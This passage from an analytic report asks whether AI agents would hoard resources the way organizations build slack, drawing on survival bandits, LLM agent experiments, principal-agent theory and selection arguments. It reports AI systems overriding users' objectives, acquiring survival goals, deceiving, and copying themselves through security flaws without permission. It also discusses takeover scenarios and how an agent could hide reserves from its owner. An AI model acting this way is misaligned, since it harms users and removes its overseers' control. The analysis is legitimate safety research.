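Reserves matter most to an agent that can go broke. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analyze this with a model called a survival bandit, after the "bandit" problems in which a gambler chooses among slot machines. An agent has a budget b and picks an action that brings an uncertain reward R, which may be negative. Its next budget is

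b(next) = b + max(−b, R)

The budget therefore cannot fall below zero, and the agent has to stop when the budget runs out. The agent's only goal is to maximize its total reward, and nobody has told it to be cautious or bold.

The danger of going broke affects its choices in two opposite ways. If it goes broke, it loses everything it could have earned later, which is a reason to play safe. But it cannot lose more than it has, which is a reason to gamble. Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate this with a player who has $1 and chooses a coin in each round. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin pays $10 half the time and costs $10 the other half, so on average it pays nothing. These are the average final sums if the player makes the best choices after the first round:

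| Rounds in the game | Silver coin first | Gold coin first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6.50 | $6.88 |
| 10 | $11.00 | $10.00 |

In a short game, the player has little future income to protect, so she should start with the gold coin. If she loses the toss, she owes $10 but can pay only $1. In a long game, the future income from staying in is worth more than the gamble.

A large budget removes both effects. For any number of remaining rounds, there is a budget above which the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward, and this threshold falls as the end approaches. Similarly, Dutta and Radner's profit-maximizing firm stops adding to its cushion at a certain level. In both models, the threat of ruin explains why an agent protects a small reserve but not why it would want an unlimited one. The agent in the survival bandit keeps collecting rewards when it is rich, but only because it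 was built to maximize them.

Because the agent's losses are limited, its best choice can be worse for the people it works for. In another example from the paper, an AI assistant has one answer left to give and stops if the user's satisfaction, now at 10 points, falls to zero. A detailed answer has a 95 percent chance of adding 10 points and a 5 percent chance of subtracting 100. A moderate answer has a 90 percent chance of adding 10 and a 10 percent chance of subtracting 20. The moderate answer is better for the user, with an average gain of 7 points against 4.5. But the assistant can lose no more than its 10 points, so its average gain is 8 from the moderate answer and 9 from the detailed one. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 would not change the assistant's choice. The designer would have to make a safer answer more rewarding.

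Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the coin game to five language models from early 2025 and told them to maximize expected returns. All five chose silver in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when they could think for as long as they needed, and silver when told to answer quickly. The other two models, which had no special reasoning abilities, chose silver. The researchers suggest that limited reasoning makes models more cautious, but present this as an illustration without statistical weight.

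Another, simpler explanation is that someone in a hurry may just compare the silver coin's $1 with the gold coin's average of $0 and take the silver. If the gold coin had paid $14 instead of $10, its average would have been $2, and the same shortcut would have favored gold. Claude's quick answer did mention the danger of going broke, but the other two gave no reason. Choosing gold doesn't prove careful reasoning either. o3 and Gemini worked out the expected sums, while Claude assumed that a loss would leave it with −$9 and chose gold anyway, for the chance of a bigger bankroll.

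### Do these agents settle for good enough?

Nearly all the instructions in these tests are to make as much money as possible or keep costs as low as possible. An agent may still satisfice if it can't find the best plan or stops looking for it.

The small models in Amar's games ordered as if they had a threshold for sufficient stock. One retailer's orders over 12 rounds were 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0. Two of the models ordered nothing in 39 to 60 percent of their decisions, often with the explanation that current stock and incoming shipments should cover demand. Artinger and colleagues warned that a threshold can be the best strategy, for instance if every delivery carries a fixed charge. This game had no such charge, so satisficing is a more likely explanation. The retailer's orders averaged 10.5 units a round while its customers bought about 12, so it was running its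 stock down even though its orders swung widely.

Fan and colleagues also studied bargaining, using 8,647 cases in which a model bought the same item again from the same honest supplier. Sixteen of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting the price down over the year. They may have accepted a price because it had been good enough before, as Levitt and March expect organizations to stick with a routine that works. But the models may also have lost track of what they had paid. The software deleted the oldest messages whenever the record of a run became too long, and after that a model had access to an earlier price only if it had saved a note of it.

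Effort varied too. Claude Opus 4.7 got through the 365-day year in 432 turns, barely more than one a day, while Gemini 3.5 Flash took 2,628. Opus 4.7 was still the best of the 18 models at bargaining and avoiding fraud, though its profits were only average. Models with the same open-ended goal can therefore differ greatly in how often they stop to reconsider, but a turn can contain a dozen actions, so taking fewer turns doesn't necessarily mean that a model searched less.

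None of this shows whether an agent would stop gathering resources once it had enough, because more money always improves the score in these businesses. Researchers could test this by asking the agent to finish the year with ¥200,000 and telling it that anything above that has no value. A satisficer would stop expanding once it was sure enough of success, while an agent like Bostrom's paperclip maker would keep adding to its cushion. Repeating the test with targets of ¥150,000 and ¥1,000,000 would show whether the cushion depends on the target or the agent takes as much as it can.

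## How far the evidence on organizations applies to AI

Until researchers test AI agents that have fixed targets, firms and agencies provide the longest record of what capable agents do with resources when they don't maximize. People disagree about whether organizations are a good guide to AI. Those who have compared the two have mostly written about delegation or natural selection, not slack, so parts of the three positions below are constructed from the evidence and have no known defender.

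### Three readings of the record

On one reading, the evidence on organizations supports the claim about AI, because organizations keep what they get even when nobody has worked out that keeping it is best. Firms with excess cash often still had it five years later, and universities cut staff while protecting their endowments. Selection may strengthen the pattern, since Dutta and Radner proved that a firm with a fixed ceiling on its cash is certain to fail eventually. An AI agent could then hoard resources without a drive to maximize, as long as it had an income, no strong reason to part with it, and rivals that failed more often because they saved less.

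The part about keeping resources is a construction, but Hendrycks (2023) argues for the part about selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he argues that competition among companies and armies will favor AI agents that preserve themselves and gain power. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has also compared AI with organizations. In a passage quoted in the economist Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias blog post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Christiano lists "corrupt bureaucrats" and "companies obsessed with growth" among the patterns that tend to expand their own influence unless something stops them.

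On the opposite reading, organizations are evidence of restraint. Managers with less to fear from takeovers seem to have chosen a quiet life, the Department of Agriculture tried to give away two-thirds of its budget, and about nine in ten listed companies did not lobby. All of them could have used more money or influence. So knowing that an agent would find resources useful isn't enough to predict that it will pursue them. Thorstad makes this point about agents in general and illustrates it with people. This report extends it to organizations.

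A skeptic could reject both readings. Organizations are coalitions of people who get tired, want promotions and can go to prison. They accumulate slack through bargaining, seek a quiet life because their members dislike conflict, and owe much of their restraint to the law. Software has no salary to negotiate or career to protect, so it might lack both the appetite for slack and the restraint. Carlier and Davidson (2020) come closest to this position in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* They reviewed economists' research on delegation and concluded that its findings don't transfer easily to AI, because the situations differ and small changes in a model's assumptions can change its results.

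Whether the evidence on organizations applies to AI depends on the cause of the hoarding. The skeptic is right that evidence about behavior that depends on human feelings or careers doesn't carry over. But some causes are more general. If a firm keeps cash because running out would be expensive, software in the same position would have the same reason to keep a reserve.

### What agents keep for themselves

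In the theory of delegation, a principal gives a task to an agent who knows more about the work and may want something different, as shareholders do with managers in Jensen's account. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield) compares getting AI to do what we want with writing contracts that can't cover every situation. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) adds the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf.

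Suppose the manager of the print shop would do the job for $50,000 but gets $60,000 because the owner can't tell how hard she works. Economists call the extra $10,000 an agency rent, and Cyert and March would call it slack.

Hanson understood Christiano to be predicting that such rents would become ruinous as AI agents grew more capable. He objected that economists had not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the rents in those models are modest. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs people to manage the kingdom, and argues it is far from obvious that the child would be better off with less capable ministers.

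In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong replied that human agents betray their principals as much as possible when they can get away with it. He thinks Hanson's argument works only if institutions or rivals would stop AI agents from abusing their position, and that we can't count on them to do so.

When Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano about his scenario, he said that it did not need unusually large rents, because AI systems could earn ordinary ones, accumulate them, and use them much later to gain influence. Research on delegation measures what an agent can extract from a task, but not what it does with the proceeds. For example, if an employee spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer, the harm doesn't count as an agency rent.

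Studies of slack cover part of what this research leaves out, because they follow what organizations do with money they already have. Many firms keep a surplus for years, but few seem to turn it into political influence, and Christiano's scenario requires both.

The rents could also be very small. A reader, Wei Dai, pointed out to Carlier and Davidson that agents who compete for a job should bid down their pay until no rent is left. They had written that agents "will" get some rents, and they changed this to say that AI agents "could". People can copy an AI agent far more easily than they can train another worker, so competition might be fierce. But rents tend to grow when tasks are complex and hard to monitor, and people may increasingly delegate such tasks to AI.

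### Standards that rise

Rising aspirations would make an AI agent hoard if its standard for "enough" followed its past results and carried over from one task to the next. Current agents rarely meet this condition. The user sets the goal, and what a model learned in training usually stays fixed while people use it. An agent can also lose its record of earlier results, as in the online store tests. Agents with better long-term memory could compare one year's results with the next, as firms do.

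The people who own and develop AI agents already have rising standards. An owner whose agent earned $100,000 last year may ask for $110,000 this year, and developers want each model to outperform the last. Some training methods also score each attempt against the average of several attempts at the same task, so the standard rises as the model improves. The trained agent need not apply that standard when it is used. But if the tasks reward accumulating resources, this kind of training keeps favoring behavior that accumulates more.

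### Reserves that somebody else pays for

Precaution transfers to AI more easily than the other mechanisms. It requires that an agent can run out of something, that running out would hurt its goal, and that it can store a reserve. Anyone who gives an agent a job and a limited budget can create these conditions. Most of the models in the typhoon simulation overstocked, but most of the agents that managed a lending company's finances saved too little to survive.

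A firm stops adding to its reserve when holding more would cost too much, but an AI agent may not bear that cost. Suppose an agent needs somewhere between 0 and 100 hours of computing time, with every amount equally likely, and each missing hour does damage worth ten times the cost of reserving one. Under the precautionary rule, it should reserve 90 hours, the point at which the chance of needing more falls to 1 in 10. If the owner pays and the agent's only goal is to finish the job, an extra hour costs the agent nothing, so it reserves all 100.

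Department heads have the same incentive when headquarters pays. The owner can restore the limit by counting unused hours against the agent's score. A satisficing agent would also stop by itself, since 80 hours are enough if its target is to be 80 percent sure.

### A surplus with nobody to share it

Much of the slack in organizations goes to their members. A single AI agent has no members to keep happy, and it won't resign if it gets no share of the print shop's $60,000. Evidence about pay, perks and surplus staff therefore has little bearing on such an agent, but evidence about idle reserves, acquisitions and influence is still relevant.

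This doesn't mean that the agent would accumulate less than a firm, because members also use up the surplus. In the earlier illustration, resources rose by 20 and members claimed 30 percent of the remaining gap in each period. If the claimed share is k, total slack is 20/k, so the result depends heavily on who makes a claim:

| Who claims the surplus | Share of the gap claimed per period | Reserve if the organization or agent saves all slack |
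|---|---|---|
| Members of an ordinary organization | 30% | 67 |
| An owner who checks the account every period | 100% | 20 |
| An owner who hardly ever checks | 1% | 2,000 |
| Nobody | 0% | Grows by 20 per period without end |

An agent without members may therefore waste less than a firm and save more. It also lacks the colleagues and unions whose objections led managers to prefer a quiet life. How much it keeps depends largely on the owner. An owner who can see the agent's account can collect a surplus much more easily than a factory owner can cut wages. But if the agent prepares the accounts and says it needs every dollar as working capital, the owner may take very little.

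Each agent in a team of AI agents is something like a member of an organization. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that hidden information and conflicting goals can arise when one language model delegates to another, as they do between people. An agent might then request more than it needs, as a department head might. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing time could replace wages, and that the rent would be any extra computing time the agent can use for its own purposes. If a job needs 80 hours and the agent gets 100, the extra 20 are a rent only if the agent has such purposes, and otherwise they are a buffer or waste.

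Researchers disagree about whether current models have purposes of their own. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry answers "nothing much". *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* points to recent evidence that agents acquire goals such as survival and are willing to deceive people. An agent's extra aims can also come from its developer, and these needn't include acquiring resources. According to a comment on Hanson's post, Phelps and Ranson found in 2023 that agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their users' objectives in a simple shopping task, and that GPT-4 kept more rigidly to its earlier alignment.

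Training can create such a taste by accident, at least in simple agents. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests, which is hoarding in the strict sense. Thorstad doubts that a language model with broad training would do this, and reports that GPT-4o called the strategy counterproductive when he described it. But an agent can recognize a mistake when it is described and still make it, just as players of the Beer Game ordered too much even though they knew the demand.

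### When searching costs almost nothing

Organizations may also show restraint because they consider so few options, like the print shop's owner, who considers only repairing the press. An AI agent that has learned about takeovers, lobbying and tax planning from its training data could easily compare thousands of plans.

Suppose the shop's possible plans are worth between $0 and $100,000, with every value equally likely, and a searcher looks at them in random order. A searcher who weighs the cost of looking should accept any plan worth at least r, where r is the point at which examining one more plan costs as much as it gains on average:

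c = (100,000 − r)²/200,000

A satisficer with a fixed standard ignores the cost c. The searchers then behave as follows:

| Searcher | Cost per plan | Lowest acceptable value | Plans examined on average | Chance of choosing one of the best 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer with a fixed standard | Any | $50,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Searcher who weighs the cost | $2,000 | $80,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Searcher who weighs the cost | $0.20 | $99,800 | 500 | 50% |

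Suppose the best 0.1 percent of plans involve seizing a lot of resources. When search becomes easy, an agent that weighs the effort of searching against the likely gain becomes a hundred times as likely to choose one of them. A satisficer, which takes the first plan that meets its standard, behaves the same however easy search becomes. Greater capability therefore removes the satisficer's restraint only if its standard also rises. Simon expected standards to rise when people found satisfactory options easily, and an agent told to make as much money as possible has no fixed standard. Even an agent with a fixed standard may choose an ambitious plan if it examines ambitious plans first.

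Searching more widely doesn't necessarily lead an agent to plans that use a lot of resources. A better searcher may find a way to repair the press with fewer resources, or realize that buying the competitor would lead to a lawsuit. Which plans the agent ranks highest depends on what it values, including how much it minds harming others.

The owner's ignorance is a more serious problem. In most models of delegation, the principal knows everything the agent could do. Despite an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers with a principal whose reasoning was more limited than the agent's. They cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of people asking a machine to make the oceans less acidic. It invents a catalyst that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. People would not have thought of this plan, so they would not have forbidden it in advance.

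Hanson replied in the comments that people must often be unaware of what their human agents could do, and that economists would have had good reason to model this if it caused a large share of real problems. His reply is persuasive for an AI agent about as capable as a good accountant or lawyer. It is less persuasive for an agent that can find plans no human expert would think of, since economists have had no such agents to study.

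Current agents don't always use the wide search available to them. In the online store tests, some models failed to bargain prices down. If they failed because they lacked ability or memory, agents will search more widely as models improve.

### Breeding and going feral

Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet the three conditions for natural selection: they will differ from one another, later versions will resemble earlier ones, and some will spread faster than others. An agent can spread this way without wanting to. Hendrycks imagines one AI that is easy to switch off and another that people rely on every day. People will switch off the first more often, so more systems like the second will remain. Resources could also help an agent spread, because an agent with more of them can do its job better and attract more users.

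Hendrycks bases this on the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average of a trait. If copies keep the trait unchanged, it says

change in average = Cov(w, z)/w̄

Here z is an agent's trait, w is the number of its copies in the next generation, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to have more copies. Suppose 50 agents each hold a reserve of $10,000 and another 50 hold nothing, so the average reserve is $5,000. If users make an average of 1.2 copies of each saver and 0.8 of each of the others, the next generation has 60 savers and the average reserve rises to $6,000, though no agent has become thriftier. If users see reserves as waste and reverse those rates, the average falls to $4,000.

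We can't predict from the equation which of these will happen. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had drawn such extreme conclusions from verbal arguments without a formal model.

Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that whether selection produces selfishness depends on who controls reproduction. Breeders made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from mating, and this process meets all of Hendrycks's conditions. AI systems are in a similar position, since people decide which ones to develop and release. Domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, because people also breed dogs to fight. In a 2026 Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry still considers natural selection a better-proven source of selfish behavior than instrumental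 convergence, which he thinks rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected.

Hendrycks expects competition to weaken people's control over AI, because a company whose agent follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than a rival whose agent never breaks the law, and so will tend to beat that rival. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive markets because of customers' preferences, regulation and liability. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses than a reactor and its makers understand it less well.

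The survival argument about firms applies to AI only if an agent's failure makes later agents less likely to behave the same way. A firm that runs out of cash disappears, but if an AI agent bankrupts a shop, its developer can start another copy of the agent. Bankruptcy would select for larger reserves if developers trained new models on the records of the agents that survived, but developers would still control the selection and could reward smaller reserves instead. Selection would work more as it does in Dutta and Radner's model if agents had to pay for their own computing and could copy themselves.

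Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, call these the "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that even the breeder scenario can go wrong, because people can judge a complex system only by its behavior and may miss rare catastrophic failures. If an agent causes a disaster once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have exploited security flaws to do so without permission. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that AI systems could also inherit traits their predecessors acquired. If one agent learned to keep a reserve, its copies could have the habit from the start.

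Natural selection requires not only copying but also differences that the copies pass on, and some copies must spread faster than others. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable test of when a system meets these conditions. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs competing and reproducing without supervision could become dangerously selfish, but they doubt that deception alone would make them so, because an agent that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish. For now, developers' choices are a better guide than the survival of firms to whether AI agents will hold reserves.

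### What is left when the task ends

An agent can build up a reserve over time only if it can keep resources after a task ends. Carlier and Davidson note that people switch some AI systems off after each run, which limits how much these systems can carry forward. A chatbot whose work ends with the conversation is like a federal agency whose unspent money expires on September 30. An agent that runs a shop for years with its own budget is more like the Justice Department, which can carry money over. Whether an agent can keep resources therefore depends on how people deploy it.

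An expiry date doesn't necessarily make an agent use less. If its computing time expires at midnight, it might use what is left on another round of checks, much as agencies spend leftover money in September before it expires. It might also store the value in another form, such as software that will help with its next task. American multinationals similarly kept profits abroad to avoid a tax. An owner who checks only the agent's balance would miss such a reserve.

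Whether AI systems can build up reserves also depends on property rules. Hanson argues that people must pay for any AI that uses real resources, and that under some property rules AIs could save their income and eventually control most capital. At present, what an agent earns generally belongs to a person or a company. Carlier and Davidson report that Hanson and Christiano agree that AI systems could therefore become rich only from the rents they manage to keep. The two suggest looking at enslaved people who earned such rents, because they too were legally someone else's property. An AI agent that wanted to keep a reserve against its owner's wishes would have to hide it or get somebody else to hold it.
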